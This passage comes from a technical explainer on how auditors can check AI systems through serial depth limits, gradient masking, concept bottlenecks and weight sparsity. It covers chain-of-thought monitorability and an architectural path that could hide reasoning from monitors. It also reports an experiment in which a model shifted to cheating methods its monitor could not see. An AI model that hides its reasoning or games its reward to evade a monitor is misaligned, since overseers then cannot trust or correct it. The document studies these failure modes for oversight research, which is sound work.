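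Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified this argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the computation that doesn't pass through a readable point, such as a written token. To calculate it, they break the computation into steps with at most two inputs each and count steps that can run in parallel as one. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because pairs of numbers can be added in parallel.

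In a network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output, the first layer takes 2 steps (multiply, then replace negatives with zero). The second takes 4 because it also needs two rounds of addition, and the output takes 3, so the total depth is 9. Strictly, depth is the number of steps in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is usually infeasible, so the published figures are upper bounds.

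*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to newer Google models. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which writes a block of text by revising all of it over many rounds. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) refines the definition and works out how looping and other designs change the result. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of activations per token. The growth formulas leave out constant factors.

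| Architecture | How the depth grows | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) | Gemma 3: 4,490 to 11,662; Gemma 4: 8,978 to 21,235 |
| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers for each token | As above, times the number of loops | Two loops double it |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from token to token | (L + T) × log D | No model measured |
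| Text diffusion, readable between rounds | About the same as a transformer | DiffusionGemma: 23,571 |
| Text diffusion, unreadable between rounds | As above, times the number of rounds | DiffusionGemma: 608,016 |
| Reasoning in activations instead of words | Transformer depth times the number of reasoning steps | 1,000 steps multiply it by 1,000 |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between sessions | No limit in terms of L, T and D | Unbounded |

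For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give a formula with the constants filled in:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 activations per token and room for 32,768 tokens, so the formula gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976 steps. The paper's more detailed count gives 1,954. Doubling the length of the text would add 26 steps. By the paper's count, no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds 17,000 steps.

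Brown-Cohen and colleagues' count for the same model at the same length is 4,490, more than twice as high, because they allow only simpler operations at each step. Counts are therefore comparable only if they follow the same rule. Even then, the measure can mislead. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a normalisation operation that handles only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights adds 12,200 steps, which Sheffield and colleagues treat as a flaw in their definition.

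Generalising from one model is also risky. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a depth of 4,096 for a test mixture-of-experts model and concluded that such designs probably reduce depth. But Gemma 4's 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model has a greater depth (21,235) than the 31-billion-parameter version without experts (13,750).

A low figure for serial steps rules out long hidden chains of reasoning, but thousands of steps, each with a vast amount of parallel computation, may be enough for something harmful. Sheffield and colleagues hope that many dangerous tasks, such as planning to escape human control, need more serial reasoning than that, but nobody has measured how much these tasks need.

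The figure also depends on which points count as readable, and the wiring doesn't determine that. Between rounds, DiffusionGemma passes on both draft tokens and lists of activations. If the activations are unreadable, its depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model, compared with 1.1 times if they are readable. Engels and colleagues found that they could reduce the activations to a blend of the eight likeliest tokens at each position without hurting benchmark scores. When they kept only tokens above a probability threshold, most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final text at or near the same position. This is good evidence for the lower figure, but it comes from experiments on one trained model, so it might not hold after retraining.

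Sheffield and colleagues avoid the problem by judging the design and training method in advance. Roughly, tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human-made material and the developer hasn't since converted them into a code for something else. They still count if later training garbles the text, so a low depth by this definition doesn't show that anyone can understand the chain of thought, or that it is honest.

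### What voids a guarantee

The most direct way for a guarantee to fail is for someone to overlook a path through the network. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of GPT-6 Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Press reports suggest that Astra loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that this kind of looping keeps depth bounded, because the loops run separately for each token and pass no extra hidden state to the next token.

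*Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (MBaert, 2026) describes a path that this reasoning could leave out. Attention reads earlier tokens' results from a store called the cache, and some looped designs reuse its slots to save memory. With ten loops and five slots, loop 6 overwrites the slot from loop 1. The next token, in its own loop 1, then reads what the previous token computed in loop 6. Hidden depth can therefore grow with every token, even though no token gets more than ten loops.

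OpenAI's public statements don't describe Astra's cache, and a commenter replied that the statements would border on lies if Astra worked this way. In MBaert's tests of arithmetic without written reasoning, Astra outperformed the other models by a factor of about three. That is surprising for a model of similar depth, but better use of the same depth could also explain it. The test scores therefore can't establish how Astra is wired, though a full diagram would.

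If the inputs are correlated, the guarantee still holds but is much less useful, because branch A can predict premium status from formal writing. If half of all customers are premium, and 80% of premium customers write formally compared with 20% of the rest, a formal message makes premium status 80% likely. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, distinguishes information flow from information sharing.

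Tools and memory can create paths outside the graph. If branch B writes a note to a database and the note becomes part of branch A's next input, the record has reached branch A. Küchler and colleagues assume that stored data doesn't leak between users outside the graph, and Sheffield and colleagues exclude people and computer tools from the system they measure. An auditor who relies on either result has to check these connections separately. Training is also outside the graph, so old records can shape branch A's weights unless the developer restricts which data can update those weights.

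The running system may also differ from the diagram, as it did in Zamba2. Rounding can cause a subtler difference. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Serving software often changes the order depending on what else is in the batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a user who sends the same prompt twice can get different answers solely because of other people's requests.

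Engineers can rewrite the code to keep the order of arithmetic operations fixed whatever the batch contains. According to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), one widely used serving system does this only if operators turn the option on. Even a request that runs alone can go through a different sequence of operations if the server reuses stored results for the start of the prompt. Anyone claiming that two users' requests are exactly independent therefore has to specify the serving software and its settings as well as the model.

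## Restricting which data can train which part

To keep old account records from shaping branch A of the complaints network during training, the company has to control which data can change which weights.

Training shows the network an example, measures the error, and computes a gradient for each weight (how fast the error changes as that weight changes). It then moves each weight a little to reduce the error. A developer can multiply that step by a mask:

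new weight = old weight − η × m × g

Here g is the gradient and η sets the step size. The mask m is 1 if the example may change this weight and 0 otherwise. If m is 0 for every example about premium customers, no such example ever updates the weight, whatever the network learns. The mask controls which weights each example can update, but an auditor usually wants to know where the network's knowledge is, which is harder to establish.

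### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used masks to confine a capability to a known part of a network so that they could delete it later. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories, trying to remove stories about trees and forests, a fifth of the data:

1. Expand: add new neurons to chosen layers.
2. Route: train on all the stories, but on selected tokens in the forest stories, block or even reverse the updates to the original neurons in those layers.
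3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

The mask affects only learning. If a neuron's activation is 4 and its mask is 0, later layers still receive 4, but no gradient flows back through the neuron.

In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised prediction error by 1.69 on hazardous-biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially harmed general prediction more than biology prediction. After repair on ordinary text and retraining on two biology examples, error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text, so the method removed some biology capability, but only a modest amount.

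These masks also left gaps. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that masking the gradients of activations still lets restricted examples update the weights that carry an MLP's results onward. Their own method, selective gradient masking, came out of Anthropic and its fellows programme and masks the gradients of the weights themselves. It needs tags on the training examples and treats them in three ways:

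- Examples tagged as restricted run through the whole network but update only the assigned part.
- Examples tagged as ordinary run with the assigned part switched off and update the rest.
- Untagged examples run through everything and update everything.

### What a mask guarantees

A network with two weights, r and f, shows how much the untagged examples matter. Suppose it predicts r + f, the right answer on the restricted topic is 10, and the developer will delete f. Both weights start at 0, and each training step adds half the remaining error to every weight that the mask lets change.

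The first example is tagged, so f rises to 5 and r stays at 0. The second is untagged but on the same topic. The error is now 5, so both weights gain 2.5, and the network predicts 10. Deleting f leaves r at 2.5, a quarter of the answer, even though no tagged example ever updated r.

The tagged example still affected r, because information passed from it to f and from f to r during training. Without it, the error on the untagged example would have been 10, and training on that example would have raised r to 5. So r differs from what it would have been without the tagged example, even though the tagged example never updated r.

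The same arithmetic suggests why masks might still work when some tags are missing. Because f already supplied part of the answer, r had less to learn, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. If the developer had thrown away the tagged example and trained r alone, repeated untagged examples would have pushed r towards 10.

Shilov and colleagues could largely close the path by tagging every example, because ordinary examples would then always run with the assigned part off. In practice, they leave 75% to 90% of the ordinary text untagged.

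*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAFT, a method that freezes an existing language model and adds two sets of neurons, one to keep and one to delete. The model then practises tasks for rewards (reinforcement learning), and answers that a monitor flags as cheating update only the deletable set. The flagged answers still affect the kept neurons indirectly, because they enter a running average that sets the step size for those neurons. Both sets are also active while the model writes its practice answers, so what the deletable set has learned helps determine the kept set's training data.

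### Exact isolation

Freezing the shared weights before training on the restricted data removes the path through f. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text and froze it. They used this model as the base for seven simulated data owners, training one new expert and a router entry on each owner's data. A router entry is a list of numbers that helps decide when to use the expert. The assembled model has 37 billion parameters.

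No owner's data trained the public layers or another owner's expert. Deleting one expert and its router entry therefore leaves the remaining parts with the same weights they would have had if that owner had never taken part. This is a much stronger statement than the one about r.

The one exception is an optional last step that jointly tunes all the router entries with every expert in place. If someone later deletes an expert, the remaining entries may keep a trace of it. Skipping this step lowered the average benchmark score from 52.4 to 51.3, which seems a small loss if the guarantee matters.

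Even exact isolation doesn't show that an ability is gone. Shi and colleagues removed from the public text everything that a classifier identified as news, yet the public model scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 77.7 for a model trained further on the news. In mathematics, the corresponding scores were 8.2 and 53.1. An auditor couldn't have learned from the masks that withholding the data would greatly affect mathematics but barely affect news writing.

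A model can also produce specific text that it was not trained on. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of documents from the mathematics set and checked whether the models could produce a near-copy of the rest. The mathematics model succeeded for 1.6% of documents, and a public model not trained on the set succeeded for 0.1%, apparently because some continuations are very predictable.

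Cloud and colleagues report a similar result for images. A network that learned to compress and rebuild handwritten digits from half of the digits, such as 0 to 4, could also rebuild the other half with little error, since strokes and curves are useful for both.

### When the shared layers keep learning

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) deliberately loosen the mask in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their design, GRAM, adds a small module for each restricted subject (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and, as a stand-in for private code, the programming language Lisp). They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. A virology batch always updates the virology module, and it also updates the shared weights with a set probability, which was 50% in the main tests on real data. About half of the virology text therefore trained the shared layers in those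 tests, so an auditor can't claim that none of it did.

Roland and colleagues score the removal of a subject by how much ordinary training would give the same prediction error, so a model that scores 0.8 predicts the subject as well as an ordinary model did after 80% of its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, topics scored 0.89 after the researchers removed their modules if restricted batches had always updated the shared weights, and 0.69 if they never had. In the main comparison on the same stories, models trained with the topics filtered out entirely scored 0.78. Most of what helps a model predict a story about aliens evidently comes from stories about other things. This share shrinks in larger models, perhaps because they learn more that is specific to each subject.

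Common coding shortcuts can weaken the isolation further. To save memory, developers often add up the gradients from several small batches before each update. If those batches need different masks, applying one mask to the total lets some batches change weights they shouldn't. Roland and colleagues solved this by running the closed-off parts with copies of those parts' weights that cannot receive gradients.

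In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026), every document always updates the shared neurons. The 1-billion-parameter model, trained on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, has 500 shared neurons in each layer and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". Each article uses a fixed, pseudo-random set of 100 sinks, so about 75,000 articles share each sink, and two articles have 1.25 sinks in common on average.

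Nothing forces an article's facts into its sinks. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the facts end up there because updates from all the other articles keep disturbing the shared neurons, while the sinks are disturbed less and learn the facts first. Once the sinks predict a fact, little error remains to train the shared neurons.

To forget an article, the method switches to the sinks of the most similar one. Recall of facts found only in the forgotten article then fell about as far as in a model retrained without that article, while facts that also appear elsewhere survived. Some facts found only in the forgotten article survived too, but the retrained model also predicted those. For example, a model might guess a footballer's nationality from her name. This is a good result for a publisher who wants an article's influence removed, but a poor one for an auditor who has to show that the model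 doesn't know a fact.

| Design | Largest model (parameters) | Weights that restricted data can update | Influence on other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion | The assigned neurons and any weights outside the masks | Direct, through the gaps |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | The assigned heads and neurons; in one test, also the tokens' starting values | Indirect, through untagged examples |
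| GRAFT | 8 billion in reinforcement learning, 32 billion in training on examples | The deletable neurons | Indirect, on the neurons the developer keeps |
| GRAM | 5 billion | The subject's module and, on some batches, the shared weights | Direct |
| Sinks | 1 billion | The article's sinks and all shared weights | Direct |
| FlexOlmo | 37 billion | The owner's expert and router entry | None, unless the router is tuned jointly |

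### Missing and wrong tags

All these guarantees cover only correctly grouped examples. To measure what happens with the others, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the part assigned to Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, untagged. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is equivalent to about 0.7% of the untagged text leaking. With up to 40% untagged, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2%. It also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

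Spanish is easy to tell from English, and the missing tags were random. Biology in Wikipedia is a harder test because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain a lot of biology. In a 254-million-parameter model, masking left a higher error on biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

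Roland and colleagues removed half of all tags and compared three methods at 400 million parameters. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, where a lower score means more of the knowledge was removed. The third method trained a core on ordinary text, froze it, and added a separate set of weights for each subject. With perfect tags it isolates the data exactly, as FlexOlmo does, which is a stronger formal guarantee than GRAM's. Yet it also scored 0.85, because the untagged virology papers went into the core as ordinary text.

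*Memorization Sinks* (2025), the forerunner of the Wikipedia design, reports that memorized text was also less well isolated when half of the tags linking repeated passages to their sinks were wrong.

Real monitors tend to miss the same kinds of case every time, rather than missing cases at random. Ward and colleagues therefore gave an 8-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles with three main ways to cheat and used a monitor that recognized only one of them. When they penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to an unmonitored method on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the full model cheated on up to 38% of attempts, and deleting the assigned neurons reduced the rate to close to zero. Without the masks, deleting the same neurons left the rate at about 22%.

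Absorption may have little to do with this impressive result. Once the model had learned the monitored cheat, it rarely tried the others, so there was little untagged cheating to leak. GRAFT still worked in smaller experiments, including some where unmonitored cheating continued throughout training. However, Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. Shilov and colleagues had found that restricted text mainly updates the restricted part, but exploratory tests of GRAFT didn't show such a strong separation. The method fails if what the deletable neurons learn from monitored cheating doesn't carry over to other kinds. The frozen model had also learned to cheat on 4.7% of attempts before GRAFT began, and masking later training can't move that behaviour into the deletable neurons.

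Ward and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating, and tagged a random 20% of the cheating sessions. When prompted to cheat, the finished model cheated on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%, and one trained without the masks cheated on about 80%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

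### Training the knowledge back in

A low score after deletion could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer expresses it. To tell these apart, researchers train the model on the removed subject and see how quickly it recovers. The model from which Shilov and colleagues deleted biology took 350 steps, or 92 million tokens of biology, to match a model that had never lost the subject. Models trained on filtered data took 350 steps with the stricter filter and 325 with the weaker one. A model treated with RMU, which tries to erase a subject after training by corrupting the model's internal representations of it, took only 50 steps.

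The masked model's small lead over the weaker filter probably means little, because the masked model was slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that did equally poorly on general text, its later recovery matched that of the model trained with the weaker filter.

GRAM also resembled filtering in how much it recovered after brief retraining. On the children's stories, its score on removed topics rose from 0.77 to 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering. When an erasure method had been applied to a finished model, retraining raised the score from 0.84 to 0.98, almost full recovery. Ghosal and colleagues found that fewer than ten steps of retraining could undo a removal of the Harry Potter books done after training, while their sink-based removal resisted the same retraining.

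These comparisons support the claim that a masked model has about as little knowledge of the subject as one trained on filtered text. They don't rule out that the masked model could use such knowledge if a prompt supplied it. Filtered models can use dangerous information given in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to do the same.

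## Checking whether designed parts do what they are named for

Controlling the connections and the training data can confine information to one part of a network, but it doesn't give that part a meaning. Designers who want a part with a known meaning usually train it to predict something people already have a word for. The auditor then has to check whether the part does what it is named for.

The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions:

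c = g(x), then y = f(c)

Here x is the input, c is the list of concept scores and y is the answer. Their x-ray models graded knee arthritis from ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs, and their bird models identified 200 species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The best x-ray models were slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, but the best bird model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

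The network's architecture guarantees that two x-rays with identical concept scores get the same grade. A radiologist can also overwrite the bone-spur score and see how the grade changes. But neither the guarantee nor this test shows that the score measures only bone spurs.

### How an accurate score can leak

Suppose the company rebuilds its complaints network with a bottleneck of a single concept, anger. The first part reads the message and the account record and computes an anger score between 0 and 1. The second part sees only that score and predicts whether staff would give the complaint priority. In the training data, staff ignored anger and gave priority to premium customers. Training could then produce these scores:

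| Complaint | Anger score | Rounded score | Priority in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, standard account | 0.02 | 0 | No |
| Calm, premium account | 0.10 | 0 | Yes |
| Furious, standard account | 0.90 | 1 | No |
| Furious, premium account | 0.98 | 1 | Yes |

An auditor who tests the anger concept will find it 100% accurate, because every furious message scores above 0.5 and every calm one scores below. But the second part can predict priority perfectly by learning that scores of 0.10 and 0.98 mean yes. Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score contains information that doesn't belong to the concept and the next part uses that information.

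*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the exact score ĉ adds about the answer once the yes-or-no concept c is known:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the four kinds of complaint are equally common, knowing whether a message is angry leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about priority. The exact score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit. If the second part received only the rounded scores, the leakage would be zero and its predictions would be no better than chance.

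### Early experiments

Researchers first noticed leakage in bottlenecks whose two parts were trained together, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) reported. Leakage is unsurprising there because joint training rewards any change to a concept score that improves the final answer. An obvious remedy is to train the concept part before introducing the final task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this isn't enough. Their model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the data. The true answer to both concepts was then always no, so the model should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The model's scores for the two concepts still varied from image to image, following the main direction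 in which the images differed, which alone is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

Leaving a concept off the list makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. They measured how often the model ranked a random yes case above a random no case, counting ties as half. Someone who knew only whether the two named quantities were positive could reach 0.875 at best, because a quarter of the comparisons would be ties. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have contained information about the third quantity. Adding a spare, unnamed slot to the bottleneck didn't fix this, because it did not reliably learn the missing quantity.

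Rounding the scores reduces the extra information they carry. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that models with exact scores were highly accurate on data whose concepts were useless by design, and that rounding lowered their accuracy to about 50%. A rounded score that is always right contains nothing beyond the true concept, but a long list of such scores can still reveal something that none of the listed concepts names. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the images. A list of 112 yes-or-no attributes can hold up to 112 bits, and recording premium status requires only one bit.

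### Measuring leakage

Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so ordinary tests tend to miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a "young" score that encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify a person as male. The paper tests for leakage by training one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information that isn't in the labels.

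A design can also get a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured how much more the concepts in four designs reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. Three designs scored between 0.052 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.0017 because it predicts the answer from the image. An auditor who used only the leakage score would prefer this design, even though its named concepts explain the least, so the wiring check has to come first.

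Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is benign, provided that the model stays accurate and that correcting its concepts still improves its answers. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a bottleneck that leaks nothing will make errors. For example, a list of animal attributes without "scales" makes it hard to recognize reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training for benign leakage directly, by penalizing wrong answers when all the concepts have their true values.

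This is a good argument for a radiologist who wants a model that responds sensibly to corrections. It doesn't help a company that must show that account status has no effect on priority, because a model could meet both conditions and still pass information about account status through its anger score.

In *Caption Bottleneck Models*, Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) replace the scores with ordinary language. One model writes a caption for an image, and a classifier receives only the caption. The researchers describe the design as free of leakage by construction, and it does ensure that visual detail can reach the classifier only through the text. But a 30-token caption can hold up to about 470 bits (15.6 per token), and its wording may depend on things in the image that it never mentions.

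### Bottlenecks in language models

A language model writes about everything, so a short list of concepts won't do. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, used more than 33,000 named concepts in Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. An automated annotator tagged over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts for training. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the company's own overview, adds about 100,000 concepts that the model discovered by itself and a residual for whatever is left. Just before the model picks a token, it adds up their contributions:

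token's score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The sum is exact for every token, and an operator can turn a concept up or down and calculate how much that changes each score. But the sum would be just as exact if most of each score came from the residual. Removing the residual would force every prediction through the concepts, but Madsen and colleagues point out that a fixed set of named concepts can't capture everything in the input. Steerling-8B keeps a residual, and its developers instead used training penalties to steer predictions through the concepts.

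An auditor should treat a training penalty differently from a connection that the architecture leaves out. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that a penalty only encourages a property, while the architecture can enforce it on every input, including inputs unlike the training data. They also distinguish two requirements that are often conflated under the word "bottleneck": the model must use a concept the way its users do, and the concepts' values must determine the output. They dispute that interpretability has to reduce accuracy, and they report interpretable language models that match equivalent opaque ones.

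In Steerling-8B, the concepts also come after the transformer. The concept module holds 4% of the parameters, and most of the others belong to the transformer, which computes how active each concept should be. The exact sum doesn't explain that computation. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept dimensions at selected layers inside the transformer, which brings them closer to the computation. But the model learns these dimensions without names, so someone has to label them afterwards, as with a sparse autoencoder.

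### Setting most weights to zero

Another approach is to leave the parts unnamed and remove so many connections that people can trace the rest. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

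The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are nonzero weights. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same prediction error.

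The clearest example is closing a string. In Python, a piece of quoted text can open with a single or a double quotation mark and has to close with the same one. The model does it like this:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive at either kind of opening mark. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
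3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where it decides which mark the model predicts.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test on their circuits. They removed each circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, and performance dropped severely.

The paper's best evidence comes from another task, in which the model has to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text to determine how deeply the list is nested. If that's right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting this unexpected error is much stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small number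 of edges.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. Keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still a challenge. The team chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. In harder tasks, some nodes still take part in several concepts. Some also carry information in their exact strength, which is also how concept scores leak information. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness, and Jacob Drori has since tested whether circuits pruned from sparse models follow the full model's computation.

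### Does each remaining weight have a describable job?

An analysis that starts from a task finds only the weights that matter for that task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights and tested whether each had a short description that held on new text. They set one weight to zero, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One rule that passed was that the current token is "import" or "from".

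To test a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. With L for the prediction error:

recovery = 1 − (L(restored where the rule applies) − L(original)) / (L(off) − L(original))

The inverse score uses the same formula, but with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing a weight raises the error from 2.00 to 2.10 (real effects are far smaller). If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.01, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it only where the rule does not apply lowers the error to 2.08, the inverse score is 0.2.

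A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25 and the rule applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition excludes the rule "always", which would score perfectly on the first two without describing anything. A rule that applied at random to 40% of the text would recover about 40% of the effect and fail.

A language model that writes 100 rules will sometimes fit one to chance patterns in the text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the best rule again on text that wasn't used to write it. The robust rate counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples reliably exceeded the threshold.

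| Model | Same text | One fresh sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

All the percentages are shares of the nonzero weights that the researchers sampled. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% of weights for the sparse models, but that range matches none of the columns and the paper doesn't explain it. An auditor should therefore quote the robust rates, which still show a large difference between sparse and dense models.

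Counting zero weights as explained makes these rates sound much better. About 99% of the weights in the OpenAI model are zero, and a zero weight needs no explanation. Adding the 15% of nonzero weights that have a robust description makes the model 99.15% "explained", even though the other 85% of nonzero weights have no such description.

Some of that 85% may have a clear role that the rules could not express. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The weight scored 0.83 and passed when rules could also use the previous eight tokens. The choice of language model also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though sparse models always did better than dense ones.

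A rule that passes its test shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. It can still reveal that a neuron's label is too coarse. One neuron in the OpenAI model that looks like a digit detector has nine input weights with separate rules, including different ones for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to speech verbs such as "said", but some of its input weights lower its activation on verbs of thought such as "believed", which the label does not indicate.

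### Pruning a finished network

Because training a sparse model takes so much compute, one alternative is to train a dense model and delete most of its weights afterwards. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, tried this on a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Removing 70% of the weights and briefly retraining lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 80.4%. The circuits for individual categories then had about 2.5 times fewer edges but at least as many nodes as before. Individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features didn't become systematically easier to interpret, and maps of which pixels mattered didn't become more faithful.

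A revised version of the study shows why the edge count was misleading. Circuits contained about 3 times fewer weights after 70% pruning and 9 times fewer after 90%, roughly as expected from deleting weights throughout the network. The circuits' share of the surviving weights rose slightly, from 22.8% in the dense model to 24.2% after 70% pruning and 24.9% after 90%. They also used slightly more of the nodes. Retraining without pruning changed most of the other measures at least as much as 70% pruning did.

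This doesn't refute the OpenAI result, because Zhang pruned a network that had already organized its computation around dense connections. A network trained with the limit in place may organize its computation differently, but nobody has yet tested this on this vision model. Zhang's study does show that an auditor can't treat a low edge count as evidence that a network is easier to understand.

### What a missing connection proves

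If the weight from one node to another is zero, the first cannot directly affect the second on any input. Anyone can check this by reading the model's file. In a weight-sparse transformer, however, training determines which weights are zero, and further training could make those weights nonzero. The result therefore applies only to the trained version that was checked and is not a structural guarantee.

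A zero weight between two nodes also does not prevent one from affecting the other through intermediate nodes. If every node fed only five others, with no overlap, a change in one node could reach 780 others within four steps. Sparsity reduces the number of paths between two parts of a model, but an auditor still has to trace every remaining path to show that the parts are isolated.

Connections outside a circuit limit what the circuit can show about its parts. The four main components of the string-closing circuit (two neurons and two attention channels) have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. This is enough to support the claim that the model closes strings this way on the tested inputs, but not that the quote neurons do nothing else, because the other 32 edges may matter on other text. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes across the whole range of training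 text, some kept the same meaning and others didn't. The bracket-counting circuit would take much longer to check because it has 283 edges on its main channels and another 1,217 on parts that the simplified account leaves out.

Even tracing every connection wouldn't show what information each one carries. The anger bottleneck has only one connection between its two parts, yet that connection passed on premium status.

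## Measuring what a decomposition leaves unexplained

Most language models are built without named concepts or sparse weights, so an auditor who wants to know what their parts do has to rely on analysis done after training, usually with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's training objective largely determines what it leaves unexplained.

### What training leaves out

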